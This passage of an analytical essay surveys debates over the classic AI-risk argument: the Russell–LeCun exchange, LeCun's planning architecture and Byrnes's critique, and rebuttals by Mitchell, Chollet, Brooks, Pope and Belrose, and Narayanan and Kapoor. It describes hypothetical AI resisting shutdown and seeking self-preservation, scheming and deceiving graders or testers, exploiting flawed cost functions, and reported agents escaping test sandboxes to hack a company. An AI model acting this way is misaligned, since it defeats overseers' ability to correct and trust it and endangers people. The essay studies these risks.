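Russell replied that he had described a particular decision process and stated its optimal solution. He compared the objection that a different process would have a different solution to denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because the answer would change if one 2 were a 3. He added that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. With his force field example, Zador concedes most of what instrumental convergence claims, since the robot still prevents people from switching it off, though without hurting anybody.

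The more important disagreement was over whether people would build in a bad objective. LeCun compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true but no reason to expect anyone to build them. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, asked why anyone would build machines that don't share our values, although she called value alignment a research challenge that was "not easy". Russell answered, "That's what we are doing, all the time," and gave the example of social media systems that select content to maximise clicks. Richard Mallah, who also took Russell's side, said one reason for such mistakes is that companies want to earn money from AI before they have made it safe enough.

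LeCun responded that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years before, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. Russell thought this proved his point. He argued that Facebook's system was not especially intelligent but was powerful because it reached billions of people for hours every day, and that its makers had still given it the wrong objective. LeCun found the story unremarkable because, in his view, people correct bad side effects when they emerge.

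Facebook's experience partly supports both Russell and LeCun. A competent company did give its system a harmful objective, which counts against LeCun's claim that only stupid people would. Facebook also replaced that objective, as LeCun predicted in his third reply. But a system that ranks posts doesn't plan ways to avoid being replaced, so Facebook's success is weak evidence that people could correct a system that does.

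LeCun then tried to list what they agreed on. He said nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so whenever bad effects appear. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system with enough power to threaten humanity's existence and a badly designed objective that somehow could not be modified. He thought existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. He said nobody created fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity, but they maximise profit, and they had outmanoeuvred everyone who tried to restrain them.

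LeCun also objected to the timing and the method. Russell had said that the argument covers any system that optimises a fixed, known objective, which includes nearly all present-day AI. LeCun answered that engineers train today's systems in advance to optimise an objective, but the systems don't use that objective when they carry out their task, so they cannot spontaneously depart from what they learned. He said that machines that could invent new strategies for an objective existed only in games and simple simulations. Until somebody had the beginnings of a design for a truly autonomous machine, he wrote, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) opened with that line and treated the dispute largely as a question of whether to spend resources on a theoretical problem.

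### How likely is the bad case?

Zador came closest to identifying the disagreement. He thought finding two numbers, X and Y, that add up to 4 was a better comparison than 2 + 2. The killer coffee robot corresponds to X = 642 and Y = −638, which is a correct solution but not a natural or likely one. Zador therefore accepted Russell's calculation but disputed its relevance. He thought such solutions were rare because few animals dominate others by killing them. But animal behavior is weak evidence about machines, whose objectives and options could be quite different.

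Bengio also summarized the dispute in terms of probability. He thought it came down to whether people can handle the gap between the objective they write and the one they want. He wasn't sure they could, but he found it reasonable to expect that they would learn to. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of success, while Russell was not, given the stakes. On that reading, the two sides could agree on every premise and still disagree about whether a 0.1% chance of failure is tolerable. But LeCun never accepted the figure, and his talk of angels suggests he thought it was too early to give one.

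Bengio also worried that one person could release a dangerous system through greed or stupidity, however good the available safeguards. He thought that as systems became more powerful, mistakes would do more harm and people would have less time to notice and correct them. By January 2026, he was warning that superintelligent systems could threaten humanity's existence, but his research on a technical solution had made him more optimistic "by a big margin" over the previous year (Fortune, 2026).

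Alexander Turner, who was working on his power-seeking theorems when the thread appeared, reviewed it more than a year later and called it "really, really confused". In his view, the participants should have specified an environment to represent the real world, stated what kinds of objective they expected an agent to have, and then debated how likely it was that seeking power would be optimal. Or they could have debated how likely training was to produce power-seeking behaviour. He credited the Scientific American article with one good question, which was why the objective must reward seeking power if people choose it.

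Turner's criticism is fair to Russell's first comment, which proves that a dangerous case exists but doesn't show how common such cases are. It is less fair to the later exchange about Facebook, where Russell and LeCun argued about which objectives people actually give their systems and how often they get them wrong, since Turner's theorems couldn't have settled those questions.

### The agent LeCun proposes

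LeCun had said in 2019 that nobody had a design for an autonomous machine. Three years later he published one. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent that plans with a world model, a learned simulator that predicts how a situation will change if the agent takes a given action. The agent works in a loop:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
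2. An "actor" module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. A cost module gives each predicted state a number, which is higher the worse the state is for the agent, and adds the numbers up.
5. The actor revises the sequence until it finds one with a low total cost.
6. The agent carries out the first action, or the first few, and starts again.

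The cost of a state *s* has two parts, C(*s*) = IC(*s*) + TC(*s*). TC, the trainable critic, learns to predict future costs so that the agent doesn't have to simulate everything. IC, the intrinsic cost, holds the agent's basic drives, and the agent ultimately aims to minimise it over the long run. LeCun writes that IC must be "immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)", to prevent the agent from drifting towards bad behaviour.

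This agent is close to the one in the classic argument. It has an explicit objective that its designers set in advance, it looks far ahead, and it searches for the actions that best serve that objective. Unlike the coffee robot, it has many drives at once, and a configurator module can direct it to new tasks. It can also turn a practised plan into a reflex and perform it without using the cost module. Russell's reasoning applies to the agent when it plans.

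The paper also departs from two of LeCun's earlier statements. In the 2019 thread, he wanted a mechanism for adding terms to the objective whenever bad behaviour appeared, but the paper rules out external changes to the objective's core. He may mean only that nobody should alter a running agent's drives, in which case engineers could still revise them between versions. Before the thread, he had told the BBC that nobody would build robots with human drives such as hunger and self-preservation, according to a magazine article he quoted in the thread. But the paper proposes a robot with rough equivalents of pain, hunger and instinctive fear. Its "hunger" is a penalty for running low on energy, which would give it a built-in reason to keep itself powered.

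LeCun expects safety to come from other terms in the cost. His examples include a high cost for using dangerous tools and a low cost when nearby people are happy. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) adds violations of "hard-coded behavioral constraints". In the paper, the agent adds up the weighted terms, so a safeguard is one cost among several.

Suppose the robot's penalty is 1 for every step without coffee and 5 for hurting a person. If somebody blocking the door will move in three steps, the robot waits, for a total penalty of 3. If the person will take ten steps to move, waiting adds up to 10, so the robot shoves past. A designer could prevent this by raising the penalty for hurting a person to 1,000, as long as the cost module recognises an injury and the weight stays at 1,000. But the configurator sets the weights, so that the agent can concentrate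 on different sub-goals at different times. LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal and doesn't specify how it chooses those sub-goals. Making the drives immutable therefore doesn't guarantee that a safeguard keeps its influence.

LeCun wants to build an agent that optimises an objective, so he does not reject that kind of agent. He differs from Russell mainly in expecting its makers to specify the objective well enough. He would write a better objective and keep it fixed, whereas Russell would leave the machine uncertain about its objective.

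### Byrnes's criticism

LeCun's paper has only a few sentences on the drives that would make an agent kind. Byrnes (2023) argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that they leave out the hardest part. Some of the other proposed drives would work against human control. An agent that wants to avoid hunger, and realises that people might not recharge it, has a reason to manipulate them or secure its own power supply. An agent driven by curiosity has a reason to escape people who give it nothing interesting to do. Designers could remove hunger, but Byrnes thinks a capable agent may need curiosity to work at all.

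Byrnes then tries to work out how to build drives that would make the robot kind. People could watch video from its camera and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether somebody nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers would train a network to predict the scores, freeze it and put it in the intrinsic cost module. Byrnes says the agent could then score very well by strapping people into beds and keeping them on a heroin drip, so delirious that they continually thank it. He argues that nothing in the design gives us good reason to think the agent wouldn't do this, though he doesn't claim that it certainly would.

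The frozen network has to judge situations unlike any that people scored, and the critic has to estimate the cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried, so both will make mistakes. A planner that searches widely for low costs will tend to find the mistakes that make a bad plan look good. Bengio had raised a similar problem in the 2019 thread. LeCun had suggested that powerful AI systems could set the objectives of other AI systems, much as one network judges another's output in a generative adversarial network. Bengio answered that such judges tend to be biased, and that optimising against a judge that never changes doesn't work, an objection that also applies to a frozen cost module.

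One reader objected that the cost module would receive the agent's internal description of a scene rather than raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might help the network generalise. But it would make the scoring harder, since people would have to interpret these descriptions, which would keep changing as the agent learned while the module that reads them stayed the same. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, another writer's reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to the architecture that might meet his objections.

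Byrnes admits that his scoring scheme is a guess at what LeCun had in mind, and he invites LeCun to correct it. He also concedes that people, whose brains inspired the design, are sometimes kind, which suggests that suitable drives are possible. His criticism shows that LeCun has not specified an objective that would make the agent safe, but not that specifying one is impossible.

LeCun appears not to have answered Byrnes directly. On Twitter he has said that alignment will be "manageable & less difficult than many have claimed", and that until somebody has a design for human-level AI, the rest is "mere speculation". He said much the same in 2019, but the lack of a design is a less convincing reason to postpone the question now that he has published an architecture, because Byrnes's objections concern particular modules in it.

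### LeCun's position in 2025 and 2026

LeCun has since left Facebook's parent company, Meta, to build such systems at his own company, AMI Labs. In *The entire industry is digging the same trench*, Knees and Holtermann (2026) reported in March that AMI Labs had raised €890 million to develop world models for robots and industry, and that LeCun considers language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. He said in a May 2025 interview, excerpted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, that scaling up language models would not produce human-level intelligence. In a Paris talk transcribed on the same page, he called for systems that plan actions to fulfil an objective and are "controllable and safe by design", instead of relying on fine-tuning as language models do. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises a session where he compared such built-in guardrails with the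 engineering that makes aircraft safe.

In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun says there is "no question" that machines will eventually match human intelligence in every domain. He says a machine with a world model could work out which interventions lead to a target state that somebody specifies. Even if such systems are better than people at research, he says, "we will still be their boss". In support, he compares them to a staff of research assistants, but he doesn't explain why a system that plans towards a target would always accept a new one.

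LeCun treats planning as a protection. In an April 2026 lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that producing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous". He has a point, since a robot that can't foresee an injury can't avoid causing one. But the same ability lets the coffee robot predict that being switched off would stop it from getting the coffee. Whether prediction makes a machine safer depends on the machine's objective, which is also where Russell and LeCun's 2019 argument ended.

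His recent public statements put more weight on AI's capability and pace. According to Park (2026), in the Korean news report *Yann LeCun: “AI Ruling Humanity Is Science Fiction”*, he told a press event in Seoul in October 2026 that an AI takeover was science fiction and that present systems aren't clever enough to control humanity. He argued that AI advances gradually and in many fields at once, so no system will suddenly appear with the power to dominate people. He thought that developing AI would be safer than building jets, given suitable safety standards. He also said that fine-tuning can keep language models from giving dangerous answers, a more favorable view of that method than he had expressed in Paris.

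Autonomous agents are no longer hypothetical. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked LeCun about recent incidents in which AI agents went out of bounds, including one in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun called such incidents entirely preventable. He said "Those agents are doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do" and blamed the isolated test environments that should have contained them, which he called "leaky and horribly designed".

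Russell could accept almost every word of that description, since his argument has always been about machines that cause harm while doing what people asked. LeCun sees an ordinary failure that better engineers would have avoided. The agents also run on language models, which he has never recommended as a basis for autonomous systems. Still, in 2019 he thought that only very foolish people would build a powerful machine without proper safeguards, and by his own account a leading AI company has now run capable agents with safeguards that didn't work.

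## Other published rebuttals and the premise each one denies

LeCun accepted most of the reasoning about Russell's coffee robot but denied that competent people would build one. Five other well-known rebuttals, published between 2017 and 2025, deny different premises. They seldom specify which premise they deny, and two barely discuss a machine's objectives.

### Superintelligence without common sense

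Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, responded to Russell's book *Human Compatible* in a New York Times article, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019). She discusses his example of a climate-control system that is told to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell objects that a superintelligence, which by Bostrom's definition would surpass people in "general wisdom and social skills", would have the common sense to see what its instruction meant.

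Russell replies to the simplest version of this objection that understanding people's wishes changes nothing if a machine's objective omits them. Mitchell, however, also denies that a machine's objective could stay separate from its understanding. She argues that emotions, desires and a sense of self are bound up with the rest of human intelligence, and that a generally intelligent machine would likewise develop its objectives along with its other qualities, by living in human society. In her view, nobody could "insert" an objective into such a machine. It could not be generally intelligent without values and social judgment, and these would restrain it.

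This denies the orthogonality thesis, the first half of premise 3. By Mitchell's argument, the agent in the conditional test can't exist.

Mitchell admits that she can't prove her view. Her evidence comes only from human minds, and even that evidence is mixed, because some people with excellent social judgment use it to pursue cruel ends. She also cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast. He answered "perhaps not", because a mind has no access to the calculations its own neurons perform. Language models partly support his answer, since they can make mistakes on long sums even though their hardware does billions of sums a second. But a model with access to software can write a short program and get the right answer, so it combines broad knowledge with the speed and precision of a computer, which Mitchell doubted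 a general intelligence could do.

Mitchell expected general AI to take "many decades, if not centuries". At least the longer end of that forecast is out of date. By late 2026, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still fail at some things people find easy. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that we should expect such failures even from the most capable systems, and that they don't by themselves show a lack of outstanding general intelligence. If so, great ability doesn't guarantee common sense, which counts against Mitchell's main premise. But this doesn't show that a very able machine would hold on to a monstrous goal, because making occasional errors is different from having a settled aim.

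Mitchell has since objected to the method as well. In a December 2022 Quanta article, quoted in Mind Matters (2022), she wrote that AI alignment looks to many outsiders "something like a religion", with revered leaders and unquestioned doctrine.

The following June, Mitchell and LeCun debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in public. Complexity Digest's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* gives the motion as "AI research and development poses an existential threat." Mitchell said that the threat was science fiction, that machines would remain below human level for a long time, and that a truly intelligent machine would work out what people wanted. LeCun thought that superhuman machines were coming but that people would keep them under control. So although both opposed the motion, they disagreed about premise 1. Tegmark and Bengio claimed only that nobody could rule out catastrophe.

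Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, and afterwards 61% did. The voting system failed on the night, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and the six-point drop could easily reflect who replied. Even a reliable count would not show whether Mitchell had persuaded people that superintelligence was far off or LeCun had persuaded them that it would be safe.

### Intelligence and its environment

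François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, disputes the idea that AI could suddenly improve itself. In that scenario, a machine slightly better than people at designing AI designs a better machine, which does the same, until machines far exceed human intelligence. In his essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), Chollet argues that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, a culture and a particular set of problems as well as a brain. A clever person who grew up in the jungle would be, in his words, "but a hairless ape", and people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. He also argues that civilisation as a whole does most of the inventing, and that its slower parts soon hold back any part that speeds up.

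Yudkowsky replied point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the Singularity Institute.) Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems, as proof that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky answers with a rule for predicting coin flips. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of heads of

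(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

After four heads and no tails, for example, the rule gives heads a probability of 5/6. Averaged over every possible sequence of flips, it does no better than always guessing 50%, because four heads are followed by tails in as many sequences as by heads. But if a coin has a steady bias, the rule finds it within a few hundred flips, whatever the bias is. A person is more general than the rule because they would also notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. The theorem treats all imaginable worlds as equally likely, but the real world has patterns that a more general learner can exploit.

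Yudkowsky also denies that we can infer much about machines from the limits of human achievement. He argues that all human brains have nearly the same design, so judging the limits of intelligence by comparing Einstein with his neighbours is like concluding from the cleverest chimpanzee that nobody will walk on the Moon. His favourite example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed centuries of human knowledge of the game. He accepts that a learner needs some experience of its environment, but denies that it needs decades.

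These replies show that Chollet's facts do not rule out an explosion, but not that one is likely. Yudkowsky says he is judging Chollet's arguments rather than making the whole case for his own side. He concedes that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, progress might be only fifty times faster, because they would still have to wait for experiments. Chollet says that science advances at a steady, linear pace despite its growing resources. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent decades, but blames human bureaucracies, which a single machine would not have.

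In the classic argument, an intelligence explosion is a reason to believe premise 5, because people will have little chance to correct a machine that becomes vastly more capable within weeks. It is not part of any of the six premises. Chollet expected civilisation to produce superhuman AI eventually, so someone could accept his whole essay and still worry about machines that improve over twenty years. In the passages Yudkowsky quotes, Chollet doesn't discuss what such a machine would want. If someone built the agent in the conditional test, Chollet would most likely answer that it lacked the means to do much harm, since he wrote that intelligence "is not a superpower".

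*François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* presents an August 2024 lecture in which Chollet argued that large language models cannot scale to artificial general intelligence, and that their apparent progress on some weak points came from superficial, brittle fixes. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are hard to describe as brittle fixes. Chollet could still say that the systems behind them are more than scaled-up language models, because developers have added a great deal of reinforcement learning. In his 2017 essay, he also predicted that superhuman AI would take centuries and that no AI would be able to design one greater than itself. The first forecast now looks badly wrong. The second is less clear, since AI does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research but people still direct much of it.

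### Errors in predicting AI

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects to the way people forecast AI. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), he complains of "hysteria" about how powerful AI will become and how quickly. He lists several imagined dangers, including AI "that has values different from ours and might try to destroy us" (passage reproduced in Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future*, 2017). He attributes such fears to mistaken predictions and describes seven common mistakes.

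Three of the mistakes Brooks describes bear on the classic argument. The first is to treat a future technology as magic. Once people imagine a machine with no known limits, nobody can refute any claim about what it will do. The second is to imagine today's world with just one new invention added, as films often do. Brooks expects less capable and less hostile machines to come long before any murderous superintelligence, and expects people to change both the machines and the world in response. The third is to underestimate how long new technology takes to spread. Brooks says innovations in robotics and AI take "far, far, longer" to be widely deployed than people imagine, in a sentence quoted in Decision Management Community's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*.

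In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky also responds to the charge of magic. Someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner would not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. The machine would have looked like magic, but it would still have worked. The example shows that a capable system could surprise us, but it only partly answers Brooks's complaint, because it doesn't give us a way to tell which surprising abilities are possible.

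A list of common mistakes also can't show that a particular prediction is wrong, because someone who expects a machine to resist being switched off may have made none of them. Brooks's rebuttal is the hardest of the five to match to a premise. He casts doubt on the forecasts behind premise 1, and his expectation that society will adapt along the way counts against premise 5. He would probably refuse the conditional test, since it involves imagining a single dangerous machine in an otherwise unchanged world.

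Brooks has continued to make forecasts. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as writing that "we are not on the verge" of revolutionizing medicine, eliminating coding as a job, replacing the world's truck drivers or replacing scientists with AI programs. Coding is still a job, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and AI systems have made discoveries in mathematics and computer science with little or no human help. Much of what Brooks implied about intellectual work is therefore now out of date. His forecasts about physical work have held up better, which fits his point that the world outside computers changes slowly.

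### What training produces

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose base their argument on how engineers train neural networks, and they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Byrnes (2023) quotes the essay at length but disagrees with it in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

Pope and Belrose compare training AI with raising children. Parents can't see or adjust what goes on in a child's brain and have only example, reward and punishment, yet most children turn out reasonably kind. Developers can read and change every one of a neural network's internal settings, or weights. They train the network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights a little in whatever direction improves the network's score. Pope and Belrose argue that if part of the network were devoted to a secret plan to kill people, gradient descent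 would tend to repurpose that part for something that improves the score. Developers can also test a model thousands of times and wipe its memory after each test. Each generation of controllable AI could then help people control the next.

This rebuttal denies the second half of premise 3, that people find it hard to give a machine the objectives they want. It contains little about what would happen if they failed.

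The first of Byrnes's two main objections is that an easy method of controlling AI doesn't protect anyone from people who don't use it. Someone who badly wants to win a war or make a fortune has a reason to build an AI that wants the same thing just as badly, and others may free an AI from human control on principle or out of curiosity. Byrnes therefore expects dangerous agents even if alignment is technically easy, and he thinks a careful person could not put the chance of a catastrophic takeover as low as 1%.

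Byrnes's second objection is that the essay applies only to systems trained much like today's language models. He expects the most powerful future AI to work more like a brain, with one part that learns to predict the world, another that judges how good each situation is, and learning that never stops. Human brains also learn continually, yet that learning can leave a person's secret desire in place for years. Tests are also less informative about a system that keeps learning, because what it learns after a test changes it. Byrnes asked Pope and Belrose to promise to disavow the essay if powerful AI turned out to need a different kind of training.

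In a comment on Byrnes's post, Belrose "flatly" denied that the essay's arguments depend on AI resembling a language model. She wrote that they require only that engineers train the system by adjusting its internals directly, which would also be true of Byrnes's brain-like AI. If a system keeps learning after release, she argued, developers can let it keep learning during their tests. Her reply makes the essay less dependent on one architecture but its claim harder to support, because almost all the evidence about well-behaved systems comes from language models. Another commenter, Seth Herd, thought that people often reach different conclusions about alignment because they have different types of AI in mind and don't say so.

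A third commenter, Sam Marks, raised a problem that direct access to the weights does not solve. Gradient descent trains a model to score well, and people give high scores to answers that look good to them. A model could therefore learn to plant errors subtle enough to fool its graders, or learn to care about getting a thumbs-up instead of about the person giving it. Training would then strengthen the deception because it earns a higher score.

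Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, discuss scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training in order to pursue other ends later. Carlsmith argued in *Scheming AIs* that a well-behaved model needs fairly specific goals, while almost any long-term goal could lead a model to scheme. On this argument, there are "more" ways to be a schemer, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

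Belrose and Pope answer the counting argument with a parody. Suppose a network is trained to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. If the network is trained on 992 examples, the number of functions that get all 992 right has about 430 million digits, and almost all of those functions give wrong answers to nearly every other problem. The counting argument implies that the network should fail on new problems, but such networks learn to add. Networks can also learn functions that fail. When Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on new examples, they got networks that were almost perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on others. Ordinary training avoids such functions, so it doesn't pick at random from all the functions that fit the examples.

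The parody shows that nobody can infer the probability of a goal from the number of possible goals without knowing what training favours. Thorstad made a related objection to the shuffled rewards in the power-seeking theorems. Some of the essay's readers reply that the count was never meant to treat all goals as equally likely. They would give simpler goals more weight, and they think that simple goals unrelated to human welfare still greatly outnumber the good ones. That argument is better, but it depends on which goals are simple for a network, and the two sides make different guesses about that.

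We know that networks learn to add because they get new sums right, but the same kind of evidence can't rule out scheming. A schemer that understood its situation would also get new problems right, since giving good answers is its best way to reach a point where it can stop. Generalising well on tests does make scheming less likely in systems too simple to know they are being tested, and one of the essay's critics concedes that counting proves almost nothing about those systems.

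The essay's other main argument is that trained networks have no separate part that stores a goal. Belrose and Pope think that a network learns many habits suited to different situations, and that people use the word "goal" to summarise those habits. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans and a second network picks the one least likely to end in a malpractice suit. With enough plans to choose from, they say, the system would find an absurd plan that scores well, such as cleaning the operating theatre forever instead of operating. It would not blackmail the hospital's managers, because nothing in the second network's training would give that plan an especially good score.

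Byrnes's criticism of LeCun's robot relies on the same weakness but predicts a dangerous result. The outcomes differ because the hospital system only selects from plans that a language model has written, while LeCun's robot searches for actions by predicting their consequences. Belrose and Pope therefore answer the conditional test by arguing that training is very unlikely to produce a fixed-objective agent, and that a system with an internal objective may still not act like such an agent. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". This is a narrower event than the one given the earlier 1%, so the lower figure doesn't mean they had become ten times more confident.

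### Deployment and institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely least on claims about what happens inside the machine. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, treats AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that capability alone gives a system power, because people decide what it may do. Proponents of the classic argument assume that machines will become powerful, and they try to make those machines benevolent. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop machines from gaining that much power, with methods engineers already use elsewhere, such as audits, automatic shut-offs and giving each program access only to what its task requires.

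They expect people to have decades for this. Factory owners got little benefit from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first generating station, until they had redesigned their factories around it. The essay also answers Yudkowsky's favourite example, a program that masters a board game in hours. The program can do this because it can play millions of games against itself at no risk. Self-driving cars also improve through repeated practice and correction, but the process took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill somebody. This version of Chollet's general claim that intelligence depends on its environment is more convincing because it identifies what slows the learning down. The answer works less well for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results and practice is almost as easy as in a game.

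The essay also considers the best-known illustration of the classic argument, a machine that turns the world into paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no organisation would give control of anything important to a machine that took every command literally, because it would already have failed at smaller jobs. If told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, such a robot would break traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

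This works against a machine that misbehaves from the start, but it is much weaker against Bostrom's treacherous turn, because a machine planning one would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, and they call it "a mere engineering problem", although an important one. They point out that testers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to catch deception, and that defences outside the system would still work if it fooled the testers. They may be right, but the example of the robot in the shop doesn't support that claim.

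They address the conditional test more directly than the other critics do. They agree that training a system by reinforcement learning to maximise a single objective over a long period is notorious for producing misalignment. In one well-known case, a program learned to drive a racing boat in circles, hitting the same targets for points and never finishing the race. But they think that in open-ended settings such agents "will be more ineffective than they will be dangerous". They therefore accept part of the reasoning about the fixed-objective agent but mainly reject premise 5, because they deny that the agent would be competent enough, or have enough access, to do great harm.

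Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the matter. Russell had used an asteroid to argue that people should prepare early, which is compatible with their comparison because a 2% chance of an impact is a good reason to take more measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend research to reduce the uncertainty, but they oppose drastic measures such as restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, which they say would concentrate power and leave society less resilient.

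The fullest reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. It disputes six of the essay's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that control without alignment is enough, and that people can set "speculative" risks aside. Events in 2026 have strengthened its objection to relying on control without alignment. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face from a test environment, without needing a customer to trust them with anything first, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had written that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI and much less while they are developing it.

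Some of the essay's assessments of AI capability are also out of date. It said that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest and that there would be few intellectual tasks on which AI would "blow past" human performance as it does in chess. AI's role in programming is no longer modest, and parts of mathematics now look like such a task. Success at mathematics doesn't refute either of the essay's two specific predictions, which were that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Today's agents come closer to that than anything available when he said it.

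In November 2025 the magazine Asterisk published a joint statement by the two groups, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*. They agreed that alignment remains unsolved, so safety can't depend on training alone, and that AI should not control critical systems by itself. They also wanted independent audits of developers and a ban on unmonitored AI that improves itself. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded little, since they had never relied on alignment, while their opponents accepted that controls outside the model matter. The groups still disagreed about how soon AI would transform the world. Narayanan and Kapoor had explained why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

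### The five rebuttals compared

In the table, an objection survives a change of architecture if it would apply equally to a system designed or trained differently.

| Author | Premise denied | Kind of rejection | Would it survive a change of architecture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell | 3: a highly intelligent machine could have almost any objective | The assumed agent, which she thinks impossible | Yes, if all general intelligence needs human-like values |
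| Chollet | 5, in part: AI could improve too suddenly for people to respond | A later step | Yes, because it concerns the world around the machine |
| Brooks | None directly; he doubts the forecasts behind 1 and 5 | The method, and the timescale | Yes, because it concerns forecasters |
| Belrose and Pope | 3: people find it hard to give a machine the objectives they want; also 2, for trained networks | The assumed agent | Disputed: Byrnes says no; Belrose says yes, if engineers can still adjust the system's internals directly |
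| Narayanan and Kapoor | 5: people will not manage to correct or stop the machine in time | A later step | Mostly, but it is weaker for a system that can deceive its testers or escape during development |

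## Researchers who drop the classic agent and stay concerned

Around 2019 and 2020, several people in AI safety stopped believing in the kind of agent the classic argument assumes, or found that they could make a case for AI risk without it. Most of them still expected trouble, though not always the same trouble, which suggests that rejecting the agent is not enough to dismiss the risk.

### One machine, built suddenly

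Ben Garfinkel re-examined the classic arguments while he was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford, and found them weaker than their reputation. He explained why in an interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. Among other things, he questioned the "brain in a box" scenario, in which the world looks much as it does today until a laboratory produces a single machine far more capable than anything before it. Garfinkel expected abilities to improve more smoothly and across many systems. People would then encounter misbehaving systems while these were still weak enough to correct, and less capable systems would probably try and fail to hide their intentions before any machine could succeed.

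He also thought that proponents had drawn too much from the orthogonality thesis. Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't follow that engineers will make a machine intelligent first and give it a goal afterwards. In machine learning, the same training shapes both. Suppose a company trains a household robot on a score that measures only how much dust it removes. If the robot throws out the jewellery and shuts the cat in a cupboard, nobody will buy it, so the company has to fix the score before it has a capable housekeeper. This is less reassuring when customers can't see what the robot got wrong.

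Garfinkel kept premise 1, that people will build very capable systems, and could accept orthogonality and instrumental convergence as abstract claims. He doubted the forecasts that proponents drew from them, namely that training will miss the intended goal by a wide margin (premise 3) and that people will have no chance to correct it (premise 5).

He became less concerned as the argument weakened. He still wanted more people to work on alignment, and he took seriously two dangers that don't depend on AI disobeying people. AI might make politics less stable, or it might let some group lock in its values permanently. But he was unsure how much anyone could do about either, since it is hard to name anything people could have done at the start of farming or industrialisation that would foreseeably have helped people today.

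### Services instead of an agent

In Comprehensive AI Services, his alternative to the single agent, Drexler treats AI research and development as a collection of tasks, such as choosing a design or testing a trained system, which engineers can automate like any others. Each automated task is a service, a system that delivers a limited result, such as a translated book, with limited resources and in limited time. As these services improve, AI progress speeds up without any machine rewriting itself. Eventually there is a service for nearly every task, including creating new services. Together, these services can do anything a superintelligence could, although none of them needs plans for the world. People can still have an agent built, but by then everyone else already has superhuman help.

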